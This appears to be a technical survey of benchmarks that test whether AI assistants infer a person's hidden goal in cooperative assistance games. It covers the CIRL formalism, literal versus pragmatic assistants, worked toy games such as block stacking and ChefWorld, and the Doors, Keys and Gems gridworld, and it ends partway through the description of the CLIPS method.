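# Benchmark environments for testing whether AI agents learn human goals in cooperative tasks

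## What it means to test whether an assistant learns a person's goal

Some benchmarks for AI assistants hide the goal of a task from the assistant and measure how well it helps. In one, a person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, following a plan that shows where every block belongs. The assistant can also place and break blocks on the same plot, but it sees only what the person does, not the plan. When the person marks out a rectangle on the ground, the assistant can guess that it is a foundation and dig it. When the person breaks a block that the assistant has just put on top of a wall, the wall was probably too high, and the assistant can lower the rest. The assistant is scored on how much of the house stands at the end and how much of the work the person did, and is never asked to describe the plan.

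The task comes from *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues. It is an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant share one reward that depends on something only the person knows.

### The assistance game

The definition that later papers have kept almost unchanged comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which was also their name for the game. It has these ingredients:

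- a set of states S, covering everything both players can see (in the house task, the blocks and the players' positions);
- two sets of actions, Aᴴ for the person and Aᴿ for the assistant, which may differ;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible goals, one of which, the *hidden goal* θ, is the real one;
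- a shared reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ);
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), which fixes how likely each starting state and each goal is before anyone moves;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Most papers call θ the reward parameters. In the house task, θ is the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a coding assistant, θ could be the set of tests the finished program should pass.

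At the start of play, a starting state and a goal θ are drawn at random from the prior. Only the person sees θ, but both players know the prior. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. In some versions they move at the same time. In others, such as the one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the person moves first and the assistant responds.

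A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The person's policy πᴴ can use θ. The assistant's policy πᴿ can use only the history of states and actions so far. The value of a pair of policies is their joint expected return:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

E is the average over everything random, including the goal. An assistant that builds the same cottage for everyone therefore scores low, because it does well only for the rare person who wanted that cottage. But J contains no term for knowing θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this a strength, because the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn without making either a separate objective. It also makes learning harder to measure, because learning affects the score only when it changes what the assistant does.

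*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) described a helper that watches someone pursue a goal and picks actions to lower the overall cost, while the goal itself is hidden from the helper. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) named the general form of this problem a hidden-goal Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, a decision maker moves step by step between states and collects rewards. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues reused the 2007 title in 2014 for a long journal article that included experiments with people.

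In all of this early work, the person pursues a goal in some habitual way, good or bad, without regard to what the assistant believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the person into a second decision maker. In their example, a person who wants a robot to make coffee later would do better to explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are than to make a cup as efficiently as possible. Teaching takes extra time now but makes the robot more useful later, and a model in which the person ignores the assistant can't represent that tradeoff.

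### Reading a goal from actions

At each moment a goal-inferring assistant holds a belief b(θ), a probability for every goal it considers possible. The belief starts at the prior. After the person takes action aᴴ in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) / Z

Here πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) is the probability that a person with goal θ would take action aᴴ in state s, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The update raises the probability of goals that made the action likely and lowers the probability of the others.

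So the assistant needs a *human model*, some account of how people with each goal behave. The usual choice is the Boltzmann or "noisily rational" model:

πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, aᴴ; θ))

Q is the total reward the person can expect from taking the action and acting well afterward. β sets how reliably the person prefers better actions. At β = 0, they choose at random, and their actions carry no information about the goal. When β is large, they almost always take a best action, choosing evenly among ties.

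A small example, adapted from the block-stacking task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, shows the arithmetic. The person can put the next block beside a short stack or on top of it. Under plan A, only a block beside the stack is useful, while under plan B both places need a block, in either order. A useful placement is worth 1 more than a useless one, and the assistant initially considers the two plans equally likely. The person puts the block beside the stack.

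With β = 1, a person following plan A would do this with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and a person following plan B with probability 0.5. The new belief in plan A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.5), or about 0.59. With β = 3 it is 0.66. It can't go higher than 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds, which is its value for a perfectly rational person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. It arises because the assistant reads the action literally, as the move of someone working alone.

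The human model can also be wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who chose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they were still learning. Assistants that modelled this learning correctly reduced losses for most kinds of learner, but those that treated the same people as noisy experts could leave them worse off than having no assistant. Fern and colleagues guarded against a wrong model by starting with the Boltzmann model and correcting it from each user's recorded behaviour, at least in tasks small enough to recompute.

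### Fixing the human model

If a benchmark designer writes πᴴ as a program that plays the person, the person becomes part of the assistant's environment. In each step, the assistant acts, the program picks the person's action from s and θ, and the transition rule produces the next state. If the assistant knew θ, this would be an ordinary Markov decision process. Since it does not, it could be in any of a set of such processes, one for each possible goal.

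That is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, for a single agent. The goal is hidden and stays constant through the episode, and the person's actions are evidence about it. The *best response* to this particular πᴴ is the assistant policy that maximises J when paired with it.

The reduction matters in practice because it opens the problem to ordinary single-agent planning and reinforcement learning. It does not make the problem easy. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing actions optimally is PSPACE-complete (a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method) even when the world itself contains no randomness. Their proof relies on a person whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the knowledge, and they concede that realistic tasks rarely look like that. Many assistants therefore use a shortcut called Q-MDP, which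 scores each action by its expected value across goals:

H(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, a)

Q_θ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s if the goal were θ and the assistant knew it from then on. The shortcut assumes that all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next action. It takes little compute and is often good enough, but it assigns no value to asking a question or to any other action whose only use is to gain information.

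Using a fixed program to play the person also has a drawback. The best response to that program may not be best for other people, and an assistant's high score with it is little evidence of how well it would do with them until it is tested with them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) test conversational assistants with a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user. As a precaution, they have the assistant reason with an internal model of the user that differs from the simulator. An assistant with a perfect copy of the simulator would have an advantage it could never have with a real person.

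Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a different reduction that is easily confused with this one. In theirs, a single imaginary coordinator plans for both players before the person sees θ, so the solution includes how the person teaches the assistant. They call such advance agreement clearly infeasible with real people. Their reduction gives an upper limit on what a well-matched pair could achieve, while the fixed-model reduction gives the best an assistant can do with one given partner.

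### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

An experiment with a person and an assistant can measure at least four abilities of the assistant: predicting the person's goal, helping the person reach it, coordinating with the person when the goal is already known, and learning a reward from demonstrations without taking part in the task.

*Predicting the goal* means watching someone and naming θ, or putting probabilities on the candidates. Helping also depends on how the assistant acts on that prediction. Fern and colleagues had twelve computer science students cook dishes from eight recipes in a simulated kitchen, with two assistants that used the same default model of the user but chose their own actions differently. One usually waited until a single recipe looked very probable, and it saved people about 54 percent of their actions. The other acted sooner and saved about 64 percent. Both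 averages had a wide spread, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but prediction alone doesn't explain it.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) makes a cleaner comparison between two helpers that hold the same beliefs about the goal in a puzzle world of doors, keys and gems. One helper chooses actions by averaging over the possible goals, as in Q-MDP. The other draws a single goal at random from its belief and follows the best plan for it. When the quickest route to the most likely gem would put another gem out of reach, the averaging helper keeps both reachable, while the sampling helper may not. In the one problem where the inferred probabilities were wrong, the averaging helper failed and the sampling helper sometimes succeeded by luck.

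J rewards helping towards a hidden goal, and an assistant can do some of this without learning the goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents a method in which the assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment, roughly the influence that the person's actions have over what happens next, and never estimates a reward. The paper proves that this guarantees the person a minimum average reward, provided that the person is noisily rational, the possible rewards are spread evenly in a particular sense and the horizon is long. The average is taken over all the things the person might have wanted, so the result guarantees little for someone with an unusual goal. Still, it shows that a person doing better doesn't imply that the assistant worked out what they wanted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly argue that in conversation, when an answer can be partly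 right, earning the most reward is a different task from discovering the user's exact intent.

*Coordinating when the goal is known* means dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. This is hard, since two cooks who have both read the order can still collide at the stove, but skill at it does not carry over to helping someone whose goal is unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement learning method easily learned to build houses from a known plan but struggled to help when the plan was hidden.

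In the classic inverse reinforcement learning problem, the learner takes no part in the task and must infer from recordings of a person's behaviour what reward they were maximising. Malik and colleagues (2018) say in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this tacitly assumes the robot only watches and the human acts as an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that inverse reinforcement learning is the best response to a person who demonstrates as if no robot existed. They also showed that demonstrating this way is often a mistake, because a demonstration chosen to be informative can lead to more reward later. Learning to assist a person also differs from learning to imitate them. Fern and colleagues compare the assistant to a secretary, who learns the boss's habits in order to be useful but isn't expected to replace the boss.

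This report covers tasks in which an assistant acts alongside a person and helps them reach a goal it hasn't been told. Predicting the goal is one part of this, and a benchmark can score it separately. Tasks where the assistant knows the goal are useful as controls, because an assistant that fails even then has some problem other than goal learning. The report excludes passive reward learning, except where the assistant uses those methods to update its beliefs about the goal.

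### The parts of a benchmark

An early experiment by Fern and colleagues contains all the parts of such a test on a small scale. A person walks through a grid of 49 rooms to fetch something, such as wood, food or gold. Every room has four doors, and the person must open one before passing through. After each of the person's actions, the assistant may open a door. The score counts only the doors the person has to open. When twelve students played, two versions of the assistant saved them 55 and 51 percent of their actions. An assistant opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent. One that knew the goal would have saved 78 percent rather than 100, because the person always opened the first door.

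The *goal distribution* specifies which goals can occur and how often. Laidlaw and colleagues count fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games and over 10⁴⁰⁰ in their own. The number of goals alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because an assistant can apply what it knows about one goal to similar ones. It matters as much whether the test uses *held-out goals*, which never occurred in training.

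*What the assistant observes* also matters. In the door task, it sees the rooms and every action. *NOPA* (2023), a system for household helpers, likewise assumes that both parties see the whole state of the world and hides only the goal. If the assistant sees only the results of actions, it has to sum over everything the person might have done to produce them, and the evidence is weaker. The person's reaction to help is also evidence. In a third experiment by Fern and colleagues, the assistant suggested folders to a simulated computer user looking for a file. Revising the suggestions after each response cut the average number of clicks from 1.32 to 1.23.

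The "person" in a test may be a planning program, a program trained on recorded human play, a language model with a secret instruction, or a real participant. Programs can play thousands of games. Fern and colleagues switched to simulated users for their larger comparisons because real participants get tired.

The *scoring rule* turns what happened into a number, and the *comparison policies* make that number interpretable. A *fully informed assistant*, which has θ, shows the best score the task allows. Random door-opening yields 25 percent, so the better assistant's 55 percent is a little over halfway from the random score to the fully informed one. A better lower comparison is a *goal-blind assistant*, which ignores everything the person does but may still use the prior. A random door-opener is a weak stand-in for it, because a policy that always opened the door towards the most likely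 destinations could save more without learning anything about the person. A third comparison, the person working alone, shows whether the assistant helps at all.

### The families of score

Five kinds of score recur.

| Score | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | How much of the goal the pair reaches | Share of the planned house that stands at the end |
| Human effort saved | The person's actions with the assistant, against those without | Doors opened in the experiment by Fern and colleagues |
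| Speed-up | Time to reach the goal with and without help | Household tasks in *NOPA* |
| Accuracy of the inferred goal | Distance between the assistant's estimate and θ | Gap between inferred and true rewards in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues |
| People's ratings | How helpful participants judge the assistant to be | The study with human players by Laidlaw and colleagues |

Evaluations need to consider both how many actions the person performs and how much of the task is completed, because a person who gives up halfway also performs few actions. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore look for fewer human actions than when the person works alone, with at least as much of the house finished.

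Researchers often restate a reward score as *regret*, the shortfall relative to an assistant that knew θ from the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends this to pairs that interact repeatedly. Its "assistance regret" compares the pair's total reward with that of the best joint policies in hindsight, so it also includes reward lost when the pair fails to settle on a common way of working.

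The families of measures may not agree closely, as an experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot estimated the reward from that demonstration and then acted on the estimate alone. Across 500 random goals, the researchers computed the robot's regret and two measures of how close its estimate was to the truth. The robot did better on all three measures when the demonstration was designed to teach than when it was an expert one. But the measures correlated only loosely, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.47 (the coefficient approaches 1 when measures move together). A robot could have a fairly inaccurate estimate of the reward and still have low regret if the errors were in parts of the grid where it had no reason to go.

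## Games with two or three goals that can be solved exactly

When a game has only a few goals and moves, a researcher can calculate the best score for any pairing of person and assistant without training anything. The first assistance games were this small. They are much simpler than real assistance, but they are useful for finding out what a benchmark score depends on, because a researcher can work out the reason for every point by hand.

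### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated their 2016 definition with a person who needs office supplies. The person's preference is a number θ between 0 and 1. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The assistant does not know θ and initially considers every value equally likely. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

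Someone who ignores the assistant makes two of whichever item they prefer, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person barely prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each item is worth 1. But an assistant that sees two staples concludes only that θ is below 0.5. Its average guess is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 on the first move and gains them 4.1 on the second.

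Starting with two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while starting with one of each leads to 51, which is larger once θ passes 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, one of each remains the better start until θ reaches 51/92, or about 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that giving expert demonstrations can be a mistake.

Teaching hardly affects the total when it is averaged over all values of θ. By arithmetic from the same payoffs, the pair averages 69.0 if the person never teaches and 69.27 if they do. An assistant that knew θ would bring the average to 69.28, and one that ignored the person's goal and always made 50 of both would bring it to 51.5. The game therefore easily separates an assistant that watches the person from one that doesn't. Teaching helps only people whose θ is near the middle of the range, and never by more than 5 points.

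### Demonstrations chosen to teach

The gridworld experiment in the same paper tests teaching on a larger scale. A simulated person steers a robot, which then drives itself. The reward on each square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features. Each feature is highest at a spot that both players know and falls off smoothly around it. The hidden goal is the set of weights, each drawn at random between −1 and 1.

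To estimate the weights, the robot uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This method looks for weights under which a noisily rational driver would, on average, collect the same features as the demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration. In the expert kind, the simulated person simply collects as much reward as possible. In the teaching kind, they choose the path τ that maximises

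φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with goal θ, and η sets how much reward the person will give up to make the goal clear. On a map with two rewarding areas, the teaching path visits both, while the expert drives straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the other.

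Teaching beat expert demonstration on regret and on both measures of how well the robot inferred the goal, with F statistics above 962 and p below 0.0001. These results rule out chance, but that is easy to do with 500 simulated repetitions, and F statistics do not measure how much regret improved. The advantage on both inference measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, probably because three weights are easier to teach than ten.

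A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. If the robot assumes the person moves at random, it learns nothing from the path. If it assumes the person is perfectly rational, many goals lead to the same predicted path, and the person can't show the robot which one is right. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret its path, so the experiment measures how much good teaching helps. It doesn't test whether real people would teach this well.

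### Cooking without naming the dish

In the gridworld, the person adapts to the assistant, but the assistant still interprets the path as if the person were driving for their own benefit. An assistant can adapt as well, which gives four roles:

- A *literal person* pursues the goal as if working alone.
- A *literal assistant* assumes that the person is literal.
- A *pedagogic person* chooses actions partly to show the assistant what the goal is.
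- A *pragmatic assistant* assumes that the person is pedagogic.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) introduced a cooking game called ChefWorld to study what happens when the person and the robot both adapt. The person wants either soup or salad and can't tell the robot which. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only salad needs spinach, and soup needs the tomatoes puréed. Either player can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. They earn a reward only if they finish the dish the person wants.

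In one example, the robot at first wrongly favours salad. The person, who wants soup, does nothing on the second turn. A literal robot learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so this person must want soup. The person makes the same moves in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the robots interpret those moves differently.

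Fisac and colleagues calculated how often pairs succeed with four possible recipes. When the person was perfectly rational, a literal pair made the right dish 71 percent of the time, while a pedagogic person with a pragmatic robot always did. With a moderately noisy person (β = 5), the figures were 46 and 97 percent. With a very noisy one (β = 1), both pairs did badly, at 24 and 29 percent. Both the person and the robot differ between the pairs, so these comparisons can't show which change mattered.

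Malik and colleagues made the game easier to solve by reducing the number of combinations to compare at each step. Earlier exact methods had a coordinator choose, at every step, an action for the robot and a complete rule for what the person would do under each goal. With three ingredients and the option of doing nothing, each player has four possible moves, so four recipes give 4⁴ × 4 = 1,024 combinations per step. Malik and colleagues noticed that most of these are unnecessary. The person knows the goal, and a planner working backwards from the end has already calculated how the robot would respond to each move. The planner can therefore calculate the person's best move for each goal directly, which leaves only the robot's four moves to compare.

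The new method cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds for the game with two ingredients and three recipes. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the six-recipe version in a third of a second. The new method also works for people who make mistakes, provided the probability of each move depends on how good the move is.

One game that has been solved exactly has two possible goals, a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) and a tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato). The robot starts by preparing meat, which both dishes need. A literal person picks at random among the ingredients in their dish, and since some are in both dishes, the robot may still be unsure of the goal after the first turn. In the optimal solution, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Two cooks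 have four moves over two turns and a sandwich needs only three, so the person can wait without delaying the meal, as long as the robot understands that waiting means they want a sandwich. Someone cooking alone would waste a move by waiting.

Malik and colleagues also paired each kind of robot with each kind of person in games with three ingredients and four recipes. The table shows the share of games in which each pair made the right dish when the robot assumed the person was perfectly rational.

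| Person | Pragmatic assistant | Literal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% |
| Literal, rational | 74% | 70% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 38% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the person. The two assistants are within a few points of each other in every row, which looks like sampling noise. In the third row, the literal assistant scores slightly lower even though it is by construction the best possible partner. The assistant's interpretation mattered more when a literal assistant expected a noisy person but worked with a rational pedagogic one, and its success fell to 75 percent. As a benchmark, this version of the game is therefore much better at detecting a helpful teacher than at detecting a pragmatic assistant.

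In a pilot study, twelve participants each played four games with a pragmatic robot and four with a literal one, with between two and five possible recipes. Overall, the pragmatic robot did marginally better (p = 0.08). It was clearly ahead with five recipes, but each participant played that version just once with each robot. Ten of the twelve preferred the pragmatic robot. The experimenters had told them which robot expected teaching, and ten had technical backgrounds, so this is weak evidence about people in general. Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots.

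### Two shapes and two moves

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reduced the problem in July 2026 to a game that fits on one page. Two blocks already stand in a stack. The person adds a third block and the assistant adds the fourth, and each can go beside the stack or on top. The *wide shape* needs both new blocks beside the stack. The *tall shape* needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. Every correct block earns 1 point and every wrong block loses 1, which gives these totals:

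| Person's move, then assistant's | If the goal is wide | If the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|
| Beside, beside | 2 | 0 |
| Beside, on top | 0 | 2 |
| On top, beside | 0 | 2 |
| On top, on top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the prior probability that the person wants the wide shape. Suppose that the person places a block beside the stack. A perfectly rational person working alone would do this every time for the wide shape. For the tall shape both moves are equally good, so they would do it half the time. The literal assistant's new belief in the wide shape is therefore

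b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

This generalizes the inference ceiling, which was two thirds at even odds and is one third when b = 0.2. The remaining doubt comes from the tie between the two moves, not from human error.

The assistant's next move depends on whether p, the probability it assigns to the wide shape, exceeds one half. Placing another block beside the stack has an expected value of 2p, and placing one on top has an expected value of 2(1 − p). The ceiling 2b/(1 + b) is below one half whenever b is below 1/3.

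Below that threshold, the person can't get the wide shape by any move. If they place a block beside the stack, the assistant puts the next one on top and completes the tall shape. If they place a block on top, the assistant takes this as proof that they want the tall shape and completes it with a block beside the stack. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such an assistant incorrigible because the person can't correct it within the game.

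A pragmatic assistant gets past the ceiling by considering how a person would act with a literal assistant. If the literal assistant occasionally makes mistakes, and makes more of them when it is less sure of the goal, someone who wants the tall shape has a reason to start on top, because that move leaves the assistant in no doubt. Someone who wants the wide shape still has good reason to start beside the stack. This breaks the tie, so each move indicates one goal. An assistant that expects this behaviour can go from any prior to near certainty after a single move.

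Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in games of this kind, one round of such reasoning is enough to find the best possible pair of strategies if every goal has its own signal and the person loses no reward by sending it. Their procedure for finding the signals takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of moves available to each player, so it is fast enough to run during an interaction.

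The reason to signal can be very weak, though. At b = 0.2, their formulas imply that a person who wants the tall shape gains 0.44 points by starting on top if the imagined assistant is quite erratic (β = 1). With a more reliable assistant (β = 5), the gain is about 0.07 points, and it shrinks exponentially as the assistant improves further. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person, who acts on any advantage, however small. A real person might not notice a gain of 0.07 points and might keep choosing at random.

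More than one code can also be sensible. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a red and a blue button for requesting a red or a blue object. Pressing the matching button is the obvious code, but the reverse would work equally well if both sides expected it. In the block game, one code stands out because of what a person would do alone. Putting a block on top is useless for building the wide shape, so it naturally signals the tall one.

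### What the block game would measure

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac report beliefs and strategies rather than benchmark scores, but the scores can be calculated from their payoffs. With b set to 0.2, one person in five wants the wide shape. The literal person breaks ties at random. The pedagogic person starts beside the stack if they want the wide shape and on top of it if they want the tall one. The maximum score is 2.0.

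| Assistant | With a literal person | With a pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Fixed rule: always place beside | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Fixed rule: always finish the tall shape | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The literal assistant earns 2 points with the four in five people who want the tall shape and nothing with the fifth, whichever kind of person it is paired with. The pragmatic assistant gives everyone the right shape if they signal. With a literal person, it still earns 2 points when the person wants the wide shape. But half of the literal people who want the tall shape start beside the stack because they don't care where they start, and the assistant takes this as a signal for the wide shape. It earns nothing with them, so its average with literal people is 1.2 points.

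The designer's choice of human model determines which assistant ranks higher here, even though the game, goals and scoring rule stay the same. The literal assistant scores higher with a simulated person who is literal, by 1.6 to 1.2, but the other assistant scores higher when the person is pedagogic, by 2.0 to 1.6.

Whether the assistants behave differently also depends on the prior. Above b = 1/3, the literal assistant's belief rises past one half after a block is placed beside the stack, so it makes the same moves as the pragmatic one. A designer who used the natural default of equal odds for both shapes would therefore find no difference between the assistants with any human model.

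At the other extreme, when b is 0.01, the literal assistant averages 1.98 out of 2.0, or 99 percent of what a fully informed assistant would get. It still fails every person who wants the wide shape, but this barely lowers the average because such people are rare. Scoring each goal separately would give 2.0 for the tall shape and 0 for the wide one. This matters beyond toy games because an assistant's prior is least useful for people with unusual goals.

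The last two rows of the table show the biggest problem with using the game to test goal learning. The pragmatic assistant always places its block beside the stack. It does so even when the person places a block on top, because the tall shape then needs one beside the stack. A program that made the same move without observing anything would earn the same scores, including the perfect 2.0. With a pedagogic person, the person's move determines the shape, and the assistant only has to avoid interfering.

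The literal assistant's score is no better evidence of goal learning. At b = 0.2 it looks at where the person's block went, but it always finishes the tall shape, as would a program that had never considered the wide one. Both assistants update a belief about the goal, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac plot, but the final shapes alone give no evidence of those beliefs. Detecting goal learning from behaviour would require situations in which the same blocks are on the table but the assistant's correct move depends on what the person did earlier.

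### Which wrong assumption is worse

Since a designer rarely knows whether people will teach, it would help to know which assumption is safer. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue for the literal one. They prove that in every game with a shared payoff, the four pairings rank in the same order:

1. pedagogic person with pragmatic assistant
2. pedagogic person with literal assistant
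3. literal person with literal assistant
4. literal person with pragmatic assistant

This order, which allows ties, can be proved one comparison at a time. The first pairing is at least as good as the second because the pragmatic assistant is, by definition, the best response to a pedagogic person. The second is at least as good as the third because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal person does. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal assistant is the best response to a literal person. The assistant is wrong about the person in the second and fourth pairings, and the literal assistant's mistake leads to a score at least as good as the pragmatic assistant's. The block game fits this order, with scores of 2.0, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2.

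The theorem ranks scores, but a designer may care more about how many points each mistake loses. In the block game with b below 1/3, treating a pedagogic person as literal loses 2b points compared with the right assumption, and treating a literal person as pedagogic loses 1 − 3b. At b = 0.2, both mistakes lose 0.4 points. At b = 0.01, wrongly assuming the person is literal loses 0.02 and wrongly assuming they are pedagogic loses 0.97, which supports Milli and Dragan's advice. At b = 0.3, the losses are 0.6 and 0.1, which goes against it. The pragmatic assistant has the higher average score at b = 0.2 if more than half of people are pedagogic, but at b = 0.01 it needs more than about 98 percent of them to be.

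Milli and Dragan's evidence from people is harder to dismiss. They reused demonstrations that 60 online participants had given in a gridworld with three colours of tile. Each colour could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible goals. One group earned points only for their own path. The other group knew that a learner would watch the path and that the learner's points would be added to their own bonus. Milli and Dragan then had a literal and a pragmatic robot infer from each path which colours were safe.

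The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with the people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. With simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better.

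So the model of teaching was wrong in some way that mattered, partly because people differ. The pedagogic model better described only 70 percent of the participants who were supposed to teach, and the literal model better described the rest. Simulating that mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy by about ten points, to 90 percent, and barely affected the literal robot's. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so Milli and Dragan conclude that people also deviated from the model in other, unidentified ways.

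A more accurate human model does not necessarily solve the problem either. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse for inferring what they want. This is possible because prediction depends on how likely each action is under the true goal, while inference depends on how that likelihood compares with the likelihood under the other goals. A model can improve the prediction while distorting the comparison.

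*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports an experiment in which a trained pragmatic learner did better than a trained literal one, even with a teacher that made no attempt to teach. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the pragmatic learner scored 0.52 and the literal one 0.15 on a measure that multiplies accuracy in inferring goals by accuracy in reaching them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the paper uses "pragmatic" in a different sense. Its pragmatic learner earned an extra training reward for behaving in ways that made its own goal easy to recognise, which could help with any teacher.

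Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to Milli and Dragan by using a different criterion for safety. They argue that a pragmatic assistant's strategy gives the person more control over the outcome, even if its model of people is wrong. In the block game, for example, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it with a literal assistant when b is below 1/3. With a pragmatic assistant, a person who wants the tall shape and carelessly starts beside the stack also gets the wrong result, but they could have gotten the right one by starting on top, and in repeated games they could learn to do so.

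This is a good reason to prefer the pragmatic assistant when people can see what went wrong and try again. It is a weaker reason when they get only one attempt or when there are too many goals for anyone to work out the code. Milli and Dragan's data can't settle this, because their participants recorded demonstrations in advance and never saw how either robot interpreted them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated all their results without human players, so nobody yet knows how quickly a person who gets the wrong shape would discover the move that produces the right one.

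## Gridworlds where the goal must be read from actions and words, or changes midway

In the block and cooking games, a person can reveal the goal only through moves that also change the world. Talking is easier, but everyday requests leave much of the goal unsaid. A person who hears "Can you get the red key?" can work out the rest by seeing which door the speaker is walking towards, and an assistant has to do the same.

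### Doors, Keys and Gems

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, adapted a puzzle called Doors, Keys and Gems for a person and a robot. A maze contains four gems of different colours, and the person wants one of them. The rules are short:

- A locked door opens only with a key of the same colour, and opening it uses up the key.
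- Either player can collect keys and unlock doors, and players on adjacent squares can hand items to each other.
- Only the person can pick up a gem.
- Waiting costs 60 percent as much as any other action.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, uses 30 problems in which the hidden goal is a gem of one of four colours. The person may take a few steps and then gives one instruction. With so few possible goals, the difficulty has to come from the instructions. The researchers allowed only one per problem because more would have made the goal obvious.

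An instruction can fit several goals. The person may ask for a red key when the maze has three, or mention one key when they will need two. They may also describe both players' jobs, as in "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" In some problems, more than one gem remains plausible after everything the person has said and done, so no assistant could always be certain which one the person wants.

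### How CLIPS interprets an instruction

The method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested on these problems is cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, or CLIPS. It treats a sentence as a partial description of a plan for two. For each gem, it works out how likely the person's words would be if they wanted that gem:

1. It plans how the person and the assistant could get the gem together, assuming that both choose good actions most of the time.
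2. It runs the plan forward and keeps the actions worth mentioning, such as picking up a key, but not single steps through the maze.
3. It draws a small random subset of these actions as a *command*, a formal version of what the person might ask for.
4. A language model, prompted with a few examples of commands and matching sentences, gives the probability that someone would express this command in the words the person used.

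Adding up over all the commands that the plan π could produce gives the likelihood of the utterance u:

P(u | π) = Σ_c P(u | c) · P(c | π)

CLIPS multiplies its prior probability that each gem is the goal by this likelihood and by the probability of each action the person took, then rescales the results, following Bayes' rule. The language model is used only to score sentences, not to infer the goal or choose how to help. The researchers used older OpenAI models for this scoring because those models' probabilities were less concentrated on a few phrasings.

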